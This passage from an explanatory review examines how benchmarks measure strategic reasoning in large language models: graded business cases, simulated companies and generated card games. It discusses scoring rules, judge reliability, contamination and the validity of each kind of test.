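# Evaluating large language models on strategic reasoning: which benchmark results show reliable competence and which mislead

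## What counts as strategic reasoning and how a test turns it into a score

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. With suitable software, it can also search records, write code and place orders. People now ask these models for advice on strategy, such as whether to enter a market, how to respond to a rival's price cut, or where to put next year's money. To find out how good the advice is, researchers build benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so anyone can use it to compare models.

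Strategy benchmarks can give conflicting results, even for the same model. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, put questions from business-school cases to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, its answers covered 88.4% of the points in the instructors' solutions. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, gave the same model a simulated software company with $1 million in the bank, and in the best of three attempts it finished with $38,166. Both results can be right, because the tests define strategy differently and score it differently.

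### Two meanings of "strategic"

In game theory, a choice is strategic when its result depends on what other people choose. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, define strategic reasoning as choosing the best course of action by predicting the actions of others and adapting to them. In one of their games, eleven players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Players who pick at random will average 50, so the best reply to them is about 33. If everyone thinks that far, the best reply is about 22, and after *k* such steps it is 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which shrinks towards zero. The game is in equilibrium when everyone chooses zero, because no player can then gain by changing only their own strategy.

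Zero is still a poor choice against a group of people, because most stop after a step or two of reasoning. Kader and Lee estimate how many steps a model's answers imply and treat more steps as more sophisticated reasoning. But winning against ordinary people depends on guessing well where they will stop.

Business schools use "strategic" differently. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) describe strategic decisions as commitments of resources and courses of action that shape long-term performance. They draw on several decades of management research to list five features that make such decisions hard: complexity, high stakes, partly irreversible commitments over several periods, late and noisy feedback, and deep uncertainty.

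A baker with one profitable shop who is considering a ten-year lease on a second faces all five. The decision is complex because oven size, staffing, prices and the range of bread all depend on one another. The stakes are high because the baker's savings go into it. The commitment is partly irreversible, since the baker can change prices next week but is bound by the lease for ten years. Feedback comes late and is noisy, so weak sales in the first winter may mean a bad location, or only roadworks and rain. The uncertainty is deep because no bakery has ever traded on that street, which leaves the baker no record from which to work out the odds.

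The two meanings overlap. A supermarket across the road may start baking its own bread once the new shop opens, which would put the baker in a game as well. *What Makes a Decision Strategic?* includes both meanings by defining a strategic decision as one that is interdependent with other decisions made at the same time, with the decisions of other economic actors, and with decisions at other times. *A Formal Theory of Strategy* connects the two mathematically. It defines strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides all the others, and derives that set as the equilibrium of a game. The baker's lease is such a choice because decisions about the oven, staff and prices depend on it. Together, these accounts describe a strategic decision as a commitment of resources under uncertainty that is hard to reverse, depends on what others do, and shows its results late.

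*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a 2026 special issue of *Strategy Science*, argues that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, regardless of the depth of reasoning required. If that is correct, the available tests will influence which decisions firms hand over to AI.

### The parts of a benchmark

Nobody can observe strategic ability directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes how benchmark designers turn an abstract ability into a task, score the task with a metric, and then make a claim about the ability. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the metric is an exact match with the correct number. Strategic problems seldom have a correct number as their answer, so designers have more to decide.

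A test of strategic reasoning begins with a task. Patel and colleagues took 615 questions from 238 teaching cases, which are written accounts of a firm facing a decision. Chen and colleagues set one long task, in which the model runs a subscription-software company for 500 simulated days.

The tests also differ in how much information they give the model. In the case test, the model reads the whole case before it answers. The simulated company never shows it how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales records, cancellations and posts on a simulated social network.

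Scores from simulations depend on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory during a test. Chen and colleagues wrote a minimal harness that clears the record of the model's past actions at the start of each simulated week, keeping only the standing instructions and a memory file that the model can edit. When they reran their two strongest models in Claude Code and Codex, commercial harnesses for programming work, the models took far fewer steps per simulated day and did worse. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a simulation in which eight companies share one market, allows each model 32 replies and 60 minutes per decision period and discards any plan that the model has not formally confirmed. If a model confirms too late, its old policy stays in place, however good the new plan is.

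The scoring rule alone can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose two models each answer four questions, and a grader marks each answer against that question's rubric, a checklist of five points. The partial-credit score is the average share of points that the answers satisfy. The complete-answer score is the share of answers that satisfy every point.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Partial-credit score | Complete-answer score |
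|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0% |
| Model B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 70% | 50% |

With the same answers, Model A scores higher under partial credit and Model B scores higher when only complete answers count. Which rule is better depends on the use. An experienced manager who will fill the gaps in a draft should prefer A. Someone who will act on the answer as it stands may prefer B, provided they can tell its good answers from its bad ones. In Patel and colleagues' real data, the three models ranked the same under both rules, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 88.4% under partial credit to 49.6% when only complete answers counted. They regard the stricter figure as a lower bound, since many instructors would accept an answer that misses a point.

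A score in money also depends on a rule, even though it looks more objective. Chen and colleagues count cash on the last day. In its best run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420 and still finished second, with $11.3 million. A rule that valued the company as a going concern would have given that run a lower score.

A run is one complete attempt by a model at a task or simulation. Runs of the same model can differ widely, so its score depends on how the test combines them. Chen and colleagues rank each model by the best of its three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two, so if a bankruptcy counts as zero, its mean is about $3.8 million, a third of the score used to rank it. On Epoch AI's page for *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated vending-machine business from the firm Andon Labs, the headline number is the mean of five runs. Yan and colleagues average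 24 outcomes for each model.

A score also needs a baseline for comparison, such as a fixed rule, a human group, or doing nothing. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the *CEO-Bench* results of June 2026, turned $1 million into $12.6 million, but a fixed set of rules with no language model made $15.8 million. In *CEO Arena*, a fixed rule also beat five of the eight models. These baselines are less naive than they look, because both teams picked their rule by trying many versions in simulation, a kind of practice the models did not get. Human baselines have weaknesses too. For example, the figure of roughly $63,000 a year for a strong human player of Vending-Bench 2 is Andon Labs's estimate of what a good strategy could earn.

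### Four kinds of test

Tests that grade written answers are the cheapest to run. The model reads a case and writes a recommendation, and a grader, often a second language model, scores it against a rubric. The case can be complex, describe high stakes and leave out some facts, but the model commits no resources and receives no feedback.

Unlike written cases, games include an opponent who also makes choices. They range from one-shot guessing games to poker. Some earlier benchmarks, such as GTBench and GameBench, relied on fixed games, whereas *GENSTRAT* (2026) generates new games with hidden information at whatever complexity the researcher sets. Allen and McDonald judge that chess, Go and the video game StarCraft II involve complexity and irreversible moves over many periods, but only partly involve late or noisy feedback, and involve no deep uncertainty. Hidden cards add little deep uncertainty,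 since a player who knows the rules can work out the odds.

Simulated companies are designed to include complexity, lasting commitments and late, noisy feedback. A model new to the simulation faces deep uncertainty, even though a programmer wrote every rule. The stakes are imaginary. In many of these simulations, the competitors are built into the environment. In *CEO Arena*, other models run the rival firms and adapt, so it tests both meanings of "strategic".

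Real-world trials and forecasting tests use real events rather than an environment built by the test designer. Anthropic went from Andon Labs's simulated vending business to a small real one in an office to see whether the simulated results carry over. A real business has all five features, though the stakes in a snack shop are low. In forecasting tests, the model estimates the probability of events that have not yet happened. These tests involve deep uncertainty and late feedback, but no commitment unless the model also bets money.

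### Validity and contamination

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. If a model fails a "strategy" test because it formats its orders wrongly, the test has measured formatting. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts performance elsewhere, especially in real use. A cash balance in a simulated company has predictive validity if the models that earn a high one also run a real company well.

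Contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or outcomes in a model's training data, damages both. Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win the teaching simulation they planned to use, and four gave detailed advice that matched published teaching notes. When they asked about the simulation under an invented name, none of the models could help, so they renamed the company and its products throughout the test.

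Bean and colleagues systematically reviewed how carefully benchmark designers deal with such problems. They started with 46,114 articles from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, which they checked against human labels on 50 articles, cut them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining articles, kept 445 benchmarks and answered 21 questions about each.

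Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the articles, and 32.4% compared models with a human baseline. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so in most of these articles a reader cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

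The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers who coded the same article agreed moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect), and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It also ends before the strategy benchmarks of 2026, some of which do better on statistics. Patel and colleagues, for example, report confidence intervals. Yan and colleagues repeated part of their experiment and found that the third-placed model, Qwen 3.8 Max, which had made a small average profit, lost money in some repeats.

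Newer evidence suggests that a benchmark's name is a weak guide to what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two reasoning tests often ranked models no more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test did, although they should rank them more alike if "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by a model judge, predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. All 56 benchmarks involved only a single exchange with the model, so the finding does not transfer directly to simulated companies. It is more relevant to written strategy cases, where two tests may rank the same model first partly because both use a model judge.

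### Four views of the evidence

Researchers draw four different conclusions from these tests. Patel and colleagues hold that leading models already analyse business problems at a high level, citing how much of the instructors' solutions the models cover. Others think games measure strategic skill best, because a game has clear rules, a definite result and an opponent who responds. Chen and colleagues hold that a model has to show its ability over the long run, by keeping a company in business and growing through hundreds of days of delayed consequences. Allen and McDonald, who had models manage a fictional battery maker in a simulation called Back Bay Battery, conclude that progress in general ability no longer reliably predicts strategic judgement.

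## The view that models already analyse business problems well, based on graded cases

Business schools train and examine students with cases, in which the student has to work out what matters and argue for a course of action. Patel and colleagues at Wharton, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard hold that the same exercise is a fair test of a language model. They compare it to testing in medicine, where high marks on the US medical licensing exam led many people to infer that models could reason like doctors, although the exam is multiple-choice. Other researchers then tested models on diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the leading models did well there too. A business case similarly describes a realistic decision with incomplete information and competing interests, and comes with a good answer written by an expert.

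The two best models covered more than 87% of what instructors expected, across disciplines from finance to ethics. Scores on subjective and objective questions differed by less than a point, so skill at arithmetic alone does not explain the results. Between them, the three main models earned all but 6.2% of the 8,369 rubric points. Memorised solutions are a less likely explanation, because publishers restrict access to the cases and the team found no verbatim text from them in large public collections of training data. Patel and colleagues conclude that models can do this work and that the open question is how completely they do it.

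### From teaching case to score

BusinessCaseBench draws on licensed cases and their instructors' solutions. Language models extracted questions and reference answers from the solutions, and people reviewed every item that the team kept. The benchmark includes only questions that an instructor had explicitly answered. Its 615 questions span 18 disciplines, and strategy is the largest with 110.

An automated step then turned each reference answer into a rubric of equally weighted points. In the team's illustrative example, an American manufacturer is considering entering Europe, and the points include the correct market size, the threat from a few large incumbents, the break-even calculation, the regulatory risk, and a clear recommendation to enter or wait. Because the points are equally weighted, omitting the recommendation lowers the score by the same amount as omitting the regulatory risk.

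The model under test writes one answer, without tools or follow-up questions. A smaller model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges the answer using a rubric, the instructor's solution and a summary of the case, and marks each rubric point as met or not met. When the team repeated the grading with small judge models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the overall ranking of the three main models stayed the same, but the judges produced identical rankings on individual questions only 35% of the time. The averages are therefore much more dependable than the grade on any one answer.

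Three people with experience of grading business-school work checked the procedure. For each question they wrote their own rubric and graded a model's answer with it, and only then saw the automatic rubric and score. The agreement figures come from ten assignments that all three graded:

- Human and automatic scores had a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order throughout.
- The two kinds of score fell within ten percentage points of each other in 40% of comparisons. Pairs of human graders managed 46.7%.
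- The graders found all the automatic rubrics, and 96% of the automatic scores, acceptable or mainly acceptable.
- The model judge was more lenient than the people, by 6.4 points on average.

The judge disagrees with people only slightly more often than people disagree with each other, but this reflects inconsistent human grading as much as the judge's accuracy. On one assignment, human scores ranged from 0% to 100%. The ten assignments give some support to rankings and trends, which is all that Patel and colleagues claim for them, but they are too few to give much support to exact scores. If the judge were equally lenient across the whole benchmark, human graders would give the leading model about 82% instead of 88%.

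| Model | All questions, partial credit | All questions, complete answers | Strategy, partial credit | Strategy, complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% | 91.5% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% | 91.1% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% | 32.0% | 85.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 (added later) | 88.0% | 50.9% | 87.3% | 47.3% |

All four models now have successors, but the argument also relies on the trend over time. Patel and colleagues gave the same questions to four generations of OpenAI models. GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, scored 63.9% with partial credit and 13.2% when only complete answers counted. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 23.3 points higher on the first measure and 34.4 points higher on the second. Most of that gain came by GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 added only 2.3 and 1.1 points.

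Claude Fable 5 is a much larger model than Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet the two score about the same on this benchmark. Patel and colleagues suggest that Anthropic concentrated on software engineering when it trained Fable 5, so its skill in business analysis did not grow. Alternatively, the benchmark may leave little room for higher scores, since even a composite that takes the best of the three main models' scores on every question reaches only 92.8%. The team also capped reasoning and answer together at 10,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, which may hold back a model that benefits from thinking for longer. The case questions do not capture the difference seen in *CEO-Bench*, where Fable 5's best run ended with about 330 times as much money as Sonnet 4.6's.

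### How to read 88% and 50%

A gap between the two scores is expected, because a model is much more likely to miss at least one point than to miss any given one. If it meets each point independently with probability *p*, it meets all *k* points of a rubric with probability *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.884 and six points, that is 48%, very close to the 49.6% that Sonnet 4.6 achieved.

But the match is a coincidence, because the real rubrics are longer. The 615 questions have 8,369 rubric points in total, an average of 13.6 each. If misses were independent, a rubric of that length would be fully met only 19% of the time. Differences in rubric length could close some of the gap, since short rubrics are easier to complete. But the differences would have to be extreme, such as three points in 72% of the rubrics and about 41 in each of the others.

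The more likely explanation is that misses cluster, with some answers missing several points and many missing none. One wrong calculation can make an answer miss every point that depends on it. Some cases are also harder than others, and questions from the same case tend to be similarly difficult. Part of the clustering may come from the judge, which grades all the points of an answer in one pass.

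Sonnet 4.6 missed 11.6% of the points on average, all of them in the 50.4% of answers that were incomplete. An incomplete answer therefore missed about 23% of its points, or three on a rubric of average length. In strategy, more answers were incomplete, but an incomplete answer missed only about 16% of its points. This is why strategy ranks among the better disciplines under partial credit but slightly below the overall average by share of complete answers.

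Patel and colleagues defend partial credit as the more faithful measure for open-ended questions and treat the complete-answer score as a conservative lower bound. Their position is reasonable up to a point, since a student who omits one of thirteen considerations has still analysed the case.

But the defence covers only omissions. The team acknowledges that rubric grading does not check the rest of the answer for false or unsupported statements. An answer can meet every point and still include an invented market figure, so the complete-answer score may overstate how often an answer is safe to use. A manager who plans to act on an answer as it stands should read the complete-answer score, but still check the facts. Patel and colleagues describe the outputs as drafts, and suggest that the scarce skill will be recognising what a complete answer requires.

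Neither number comes with a score from students who answered the same questions, so it is unclear how good either one is. A capable MBA student might also miss something on most thirteen-point rubrics, in which case 49.6% would be an excellent result.

### Tests that require more than one written answer

*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) offers a useful way to compare such tests, describing each by the work activity it represents, the setting, the product the worker must deliver, and the result the grader inspects. In BusinessCaseBench, the setting is a single exchange and the product is an essay. Several other tests differ in setting, product, or both.

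*BizCompass* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs questions on theory with applied tasks. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) holds back facts until the model asks for them. OpenAI's GDPval tasks require finished documents and spreadsheets, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, runs its own version. The firm also built AA-Briefcase (*Announcing AA-Briefcase*, 2026). Vals AI's *Finance Agent* covers the research work of financial analysts.

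| Test | Task | Scoring | Leading result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BizCompass | 14,855 questions on theory and on the work of analysts, traders and consultants | Accuracy, text overlap and a model judge | OpenAI's best entry, 79.94% accuracy on eight applied tasks (2025 models) | No human scores; experts reviewed the questions |
| EnterpriseBench, consulting part | 423 case interviews with hidden facts | Model judge, 0 to 10 on four dimensions | 8.28, DeepSeek-V3 with evolving instructions | People graded transcripts; no human candidates |
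| GDPval, Artificial Analysis version | Work products from 44 occupations; 220 public tasks | Elo from blind comparisons of two outputs | GPT-5.2, 1428 (an earlier version of the ranking) | Models compared only with each other |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 tasks in four projects of several weeks | Elo from rubric, analysis and presentation | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1811 (December 2026) | None |
| Finance Agent v2.1 | Financial-analyst research | Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.2, 69.47% (19 November 2026) | None |

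BizCompass is relevant to Patel and colleagues' choice to use cases instead of exam questions. Hao and colleagues drew its theory questions from 152,077 articles in 82 academic journals, and its applied tasks from practitioners' textbooks, company filings and similar documents. In one applied task, the model calculates a portfolio's return relative to its risk, explains the figure and recommends an investment. Theory scores were less closely related to scores on consulting tasks than to scores on quantitative tasks.

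The team also trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on a collection of financial questions and answers. Its accuracy on single-choice finance questions rose from 38.89% to 51.23%, but its judged score on open questions barely changed, from 2.77 to 2.79. Training on a second collection lowered both scores. The result covers only one small, old model in one discipline, but it supports the decision to test analysis directly, because a model can gain a good deal of textbook knowledge without reasoning any better on open questions.

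A weakness of BizCompass is that its marks on open theory questions are too close together to show which of the best models reasons better. The model judge gave the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI average marks between 4.89 and 4.99 on these questions, while the same models' accuracy on choice questions ranged from 76.58% to 87.77%.

EnterpriseBench comes closer to real consulting. Its cases come from books MBA students use to prepare for consulting interviews. The model under test starts with only the client's problem. A second model plays the interviewer for up to twelve rounds and gives out a fact, such as market size, only if a question clearly targets it. A judge then grades the tested model's structure, use of numbers, business sense and communication.

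The best result, 8.28, came from DeepSeek-V3 with GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions based on earlier attempts. The same model scored 7.12 with plain step-by-step prompting. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 7.06 with the plain prompt, so the method made more difference than the newer model did.

The judge's instructions describe an 8 as consultant-level performance with only minor issues, but Yang and colleagues report no human candidates who took the same interviews. Their check of the judge is far larger than the one for BusinessCaseBench. Three people graded each of 500 transcripts, and their average score correlated with the judge's overall score at 0.887 and was within one point of it in 85% of transcripts. A one-point difference is still large, since the nine methods tried with DeepSeek-V3 scored between 6.38 and 8.28. In a smaller audit, people gave lower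 marks than the judge, especially for work with numbers.

Models look weaker on tests of finished work. In AA-Briefcase, the model works through hundreds of files per task, including emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts that sometimes contradict each other, and produces a deliverable such as a financial model or a board presentation. One of the four projects is a strategy project in heavy industry. At the launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the ranking but met every rubric criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. The same model gave complete answers to 50.9% of the questions in BusinessCaseBench. The rubrics differ, so the two figures do not measure the same thing, but the case result alone would not have suggested such a low score on AA-Briefcase.

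The 3% figure is probably out of date. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the ten highest entries in early December 2026 were all models released since September. It is hard to tell from the ranking how far they have closed the gap, because Elo ratings measure only how models perform against each other and could look the same whether every model improved or none did. Sonnet 5.5's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is also small, at 1811 to 1796 with margins of error of about ten points on each, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a single run per task.

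GDPval has the same limitation. In an earlier version, described in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, two models answered the same prompt and Gemini 3 Pro judged which output was better. GPT-5.2, since replaced, led Claude Opus 4.5 by 29 points, which corresponds to winning about 54% of direct comparisons under the standard Elo formula.

Finance Agent scores models on an absolute scale, and its leader gets roughly three in ten tasks wrong. The top fifteen models are within 4.5 points of each other. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which ranks first in AA-Briefcase, is seventh here. Inkling 2 Small comes within two points of the leader and costs $0.18 per test, compared with $4.83 for the leader. With gaps this narrow, the order at the top is a poor reason to choose one model over another.

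Newer tests have also begun to penalise false additions. In a legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, meaning an important statement that the source documents do not support, even if the work meets every criterion. Graded business cases could use the same rule.

### What happens before and after the answer

Before a model reads a case, the case writer has already done much of the strategic work by choosing the question and the relevant facts. A case about the baker's decision to open a second shop would include the lease terms and the first shop's accounts, and it would probably mention that the supermarket across the road was thinking of baking its own bread. A real baker might never have thought to ask about the supermarket. A different question might also have been better, such as whether to buy a larger oven and supply cafés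 instead.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out clarification, information gathering and negotiation, and they expect people's work to shift towards deciding which problem is worth solving. Their data weakly suggest that models are worse at this. When they sorted the questions by type of work, the lowest average score, 70.9%, was for identifying business or organisational opportunities, but that group had only four questions.

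AA-Briefcase has better evidence on how well models find facts. The stronger models passed about 55% of the criteria that needed only the task description and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Criteria that draw on many files may also be harder for other reasons. Even so, a test that provides all the relevant facts in one document probably overstates how well a model would do in an office, where it has to find them.

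Nothing happens after the answer either, so a plan that would have ruined the firm earns full marks if it covers the instructor's points.

EnterpriseBench offers a small comparison of advising and acting. Yang and colleagues also had their agents play the Beer Game, a classic supply-chain exercise in which the agent orders stock for a retailer over 25 periods. Deliveries arrive late, and early in the game demand jumps from 100 units to 400. With DeepSeek-V3, a method that stores and reuses helpful reasoning patterns came second of nine in the consulting interviews but last in the Beer Game, with costs of 56,100. A method in which several copies of the model discuss the problem came sixth in the interviews and had the lowest costs, 19,400. With GPT-4.1, the discussion method had the highest costs, and the leading methods in the interviews also did well in the game. Strong interview results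 therefore did not guarantee good ordering decisions, though the published results have no error margins, so chance may explain some of the reversals.

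## The view that games are the best measure of strategic skill

In a game, unlike in a business case, a model faces an opponent who is trying to win, and the result shows who did better without a rubric or a grader's opinion. Computers can also work out the optimal way to play some games, so researchers can measure how far a model falls short of it. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the report on a public tournament run by Google's data-science platform Kaggle, adds that head-to-head play gets harder as the opponents improve, whereas a fixed set of questions loses its value once the best models answer nearly all of them correctly.

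### What it means to play well

The theory is clearest for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins whatever the other loses. A strategy can be a single choice or a random mix of choices. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A zero-sum game with a finite number of moves may have several equilibria, but they all give the same average result, called the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy guarantees at least this value against any opponent.

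Exploitability is the amount by which a strategy can fall short of that guarantee. If *u*(*x*, *y*) is a player's average payoff from strategy *x* against strategy *y*, and *v* is the value of the game, then:

exploitability of *x* = *v* − (the lowest *u*(*x*, *y*) over all *y*)

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores +1 and a loss scores −1. The rules are the same for both players, so the game's value is zero. A player who chooses rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each, breaks even on average against constant rock and gains an average of 0.4 points a round against constant scissors. But an opponent who always plays paper wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%, so the player loses an average of 0.4 points a round. No other strategy beats the player by more, so the player's exploitability is 0.4.

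In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time. On average, it loses nothing to any opponent, but it also wins nothing, even from a weak one. Against someone who always plays rock, it breaks even, while a player who notices the habit and switches to paper wins every round. Low exploitability therefore shows that a player is hard to beat, but not whether the player would spot and use a rival's mistakes.

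Breaking even against a perfect opponent also does not show that a player is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy, but has an exploitability of 1 because an opponent who always plays paper wins every round.

### Games that no model has seen

Chess and poker fill many books and web pages, so a model may play them well partly from memory. *GENSTRAT*, in its November 2026 version, avoids this by generating new games. Its designers, at Princeton and Google, wrote a program that assembles two-player zero-sum betting games with hidden cards. The program lays out a sequence of phases, such as betting, auctions, simultaneous moves and chances to peek at cards, then samples the deck, hand sizes, scoring and conditions for moving between phases. It rejects games that run too long, favour one seat too much or contain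 rules that rarely take effect. It kept 2,000 of 12,351 candidates, and the team picked 50 of these to be as different from one another as possible.

One of the 50 games uses an eight-card deck. Each player starts with three cards and ten chips, and pays three chips to take part. Certain hands secretly let a player see one of the opponent's cards. Between two rounds of betting, each player can peek again at a 50% risk of paying a chip, and then both draw another card. When the players compare hands, a pair of jacks adds three points and each king subtracts three. A model can apply general knowledge of card games to such a game, but it is very unlikely to have memorised a solution.

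The team placed each game on five scales of complexity. It measured them by having simple programs play the games, without using any results from language models:

- State space is the number of different situations a player can face, estimated from 3,000 randomly played deals.
- Temporal contingency is how much the best choice now depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds.
- Opponent dependence is how much the relative merits of the available actions change from one opponent to another.
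- Information is how much a player gains by planning around its own cards instead of ignoring them.
- Precision is how much a small departure from the best action costs, such as a bet that is slightly too high.

Nine models played in April and May 2026 and three newer ones in September, for a total of 40,412 matches. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats, so neither could benefit from better cards. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier matches. The team estimated a strength rating for each model, with the difference between two ratings predicting the chip margin between those models. GPT-6 Astra came first at +0.72, and Llama 3.3 70B, a much older open model, came last at −2.56. The order of the top four is uncertain because their error margins overlap.

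On the eight hardest games, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 3.3 chips to 5.6, a factor of 1.7. Part of the increase comes from how the team chose those games. Its formula used weights fitted to the models' own results, which favours games on which models differ. When the team picked eight games by temporal contingency alone, the gap still grew by a factor of 1.6. Differences in stakes explain more of the increase. When the team divided each game's margins by the typical swing in payoffs under random play, the factor fell to 1.35, which halves the increase.

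Much of the gap also comes from one weak model, Llama 3.3 70B. Across all 50 games, the other eleven models lie within 1.3 chips of one another, and the top six still overlap on the hardest games. Harder games therefore separate strong models from weak ones well, but they do not yet show which strong model is best.

### How close the best models come to perfect play

The team could compute an equilibrium for 27 of the 50 games. Ten models played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategy, taking both seats. The five leading models broke even, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. For 24 of the games, the team also calculated how many chips each decision gave up compared with the best action. The leading models gave up nothing in 98% of their decisions on the easiest third of games and 93% on the hardest third. For the weakest models, the share fell from 89% to 69%. The results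 for the hardest third cover only two of its sixteen games because the team could not score the rest.

A model can break even against an equilibrium opponent without playing the equilibrium itself, just as a player who always chooses rock can in rock-paper-scissors. The leading models do, to some extent, repeat one move where they should mix. The team gave each model the same prompt ten times at points where the equilibrium calls for a random mix, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9% of them. This habit does little damage in these games. If Astra made all its other moves perfectly, an opponent who knew the habit could win only about 0.02 chips per deal from it. The figure for the top group of models is 0.06. The 23 unsolved games, most of which are too large to solve on one machine, include nearly all the hardest ones. In those games, researchers can only compare models with each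 other.

Very little of the leaders' advantage seems to come from understanding the opponent. Three models wrote complete playing programs for 20 of the games, and other models then played against these programs. Seeing a program's strategy in advance raised their margins by 0.72 chips a game. On five solved games, where responses were scored from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded almost perfectly to a strategy they could read, but scored 0.81 and 0.71 when they could not read it.

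The team also compared high and low thinking budgets in four model families. All four won more chips with the higher budget, but the gain was statistically significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it depended on three games. In 9,778 samples of written reasoning, careful thought about hidden cards and later phases was associated with higher winnings in games that required it, but thought about the opponent was not. These associations don't show that the reasoning caused the winnings, since a model may discuss its cards at length because the cards are decisive.

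*GENSTRAT* gives models hardly any opportunity to learn from their opponents' responses, even though advocates of games stress that opponents respond. In a small game with a jack, a queen and a king, both players know who holds the queen. In equilibrium, the player without the queen bets with the king and sometimes bluffs with the jack. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which called every time, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff. It should never have bluffed against that opponent, but it had no chance to find that out in a single deal.

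### How far skill carries over to other games

A ranking from 50 betting games would be of little use if it held only for betting games, so the team also tested the models on sets of games increasingly different from the original. The table shows how closely the models' ranking on each set matched the original ranking.

| New games | Rank correlation with the 50-game ranking |
|---|---|
| Ten fresh betting games, with predictions fixed before play | 0.96 |
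| Ten generated card games without betting | 0.83 |
| Three purpose-built card games | 0.66, 0.84 and 0.88 |
| A board game with partly hidden positions | 0.79 |
| A market in which two firms compete repeatedly | 0.78 |
| A contract negotiation over four issues | 0.82 |
| The last six games pooled | 0.95 |

To check whether better models are simply better at everything, *GENSTRAT* used LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by people's votes on their answers. LMArena's ranking correlated with strength on the six purpose-built games at 0.72. With LMArena's ranking held constant, the *GENSTRAT* ranking still correlated with strength on those games at 0.90. The comparison covers only ten models, so the margin of error is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00. A version of the test fixed in advance, which used three of the six games, gave 0.98, with a margin from 0.76 to 1.00.

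This is good evidence of a skill that extends beyond poker-like games and is distinct from the ability to please chatbot users. The evidence covers only two-player games with a complete written rulebook. The team built all the new games on the same software and has not tested cooperation, games with more than two players, or long tasks with tools.

The high correlations also depend on the wide range of ability among the ten models. In the board game and the market, all five leading models finished above average and the other five finished below. The ranking is less useful for choosing among the leaders. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in the three card games.

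The evidence also does not extend to simulated companies. *GENSTRAT* reports the same score, +0.45, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5, which is closely related to Fable 5.1, far outperformed Sonnet 4.6 in *CEO-Bench*.

### Measuring depth of reasoning instead

Distance from equilibrium shows how much a model loses through its mistakes, but not how it came to make them. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how many steps of reasoning about the other player lie behind a model's choices, as Kader and Lee do. Their method comes from behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play.

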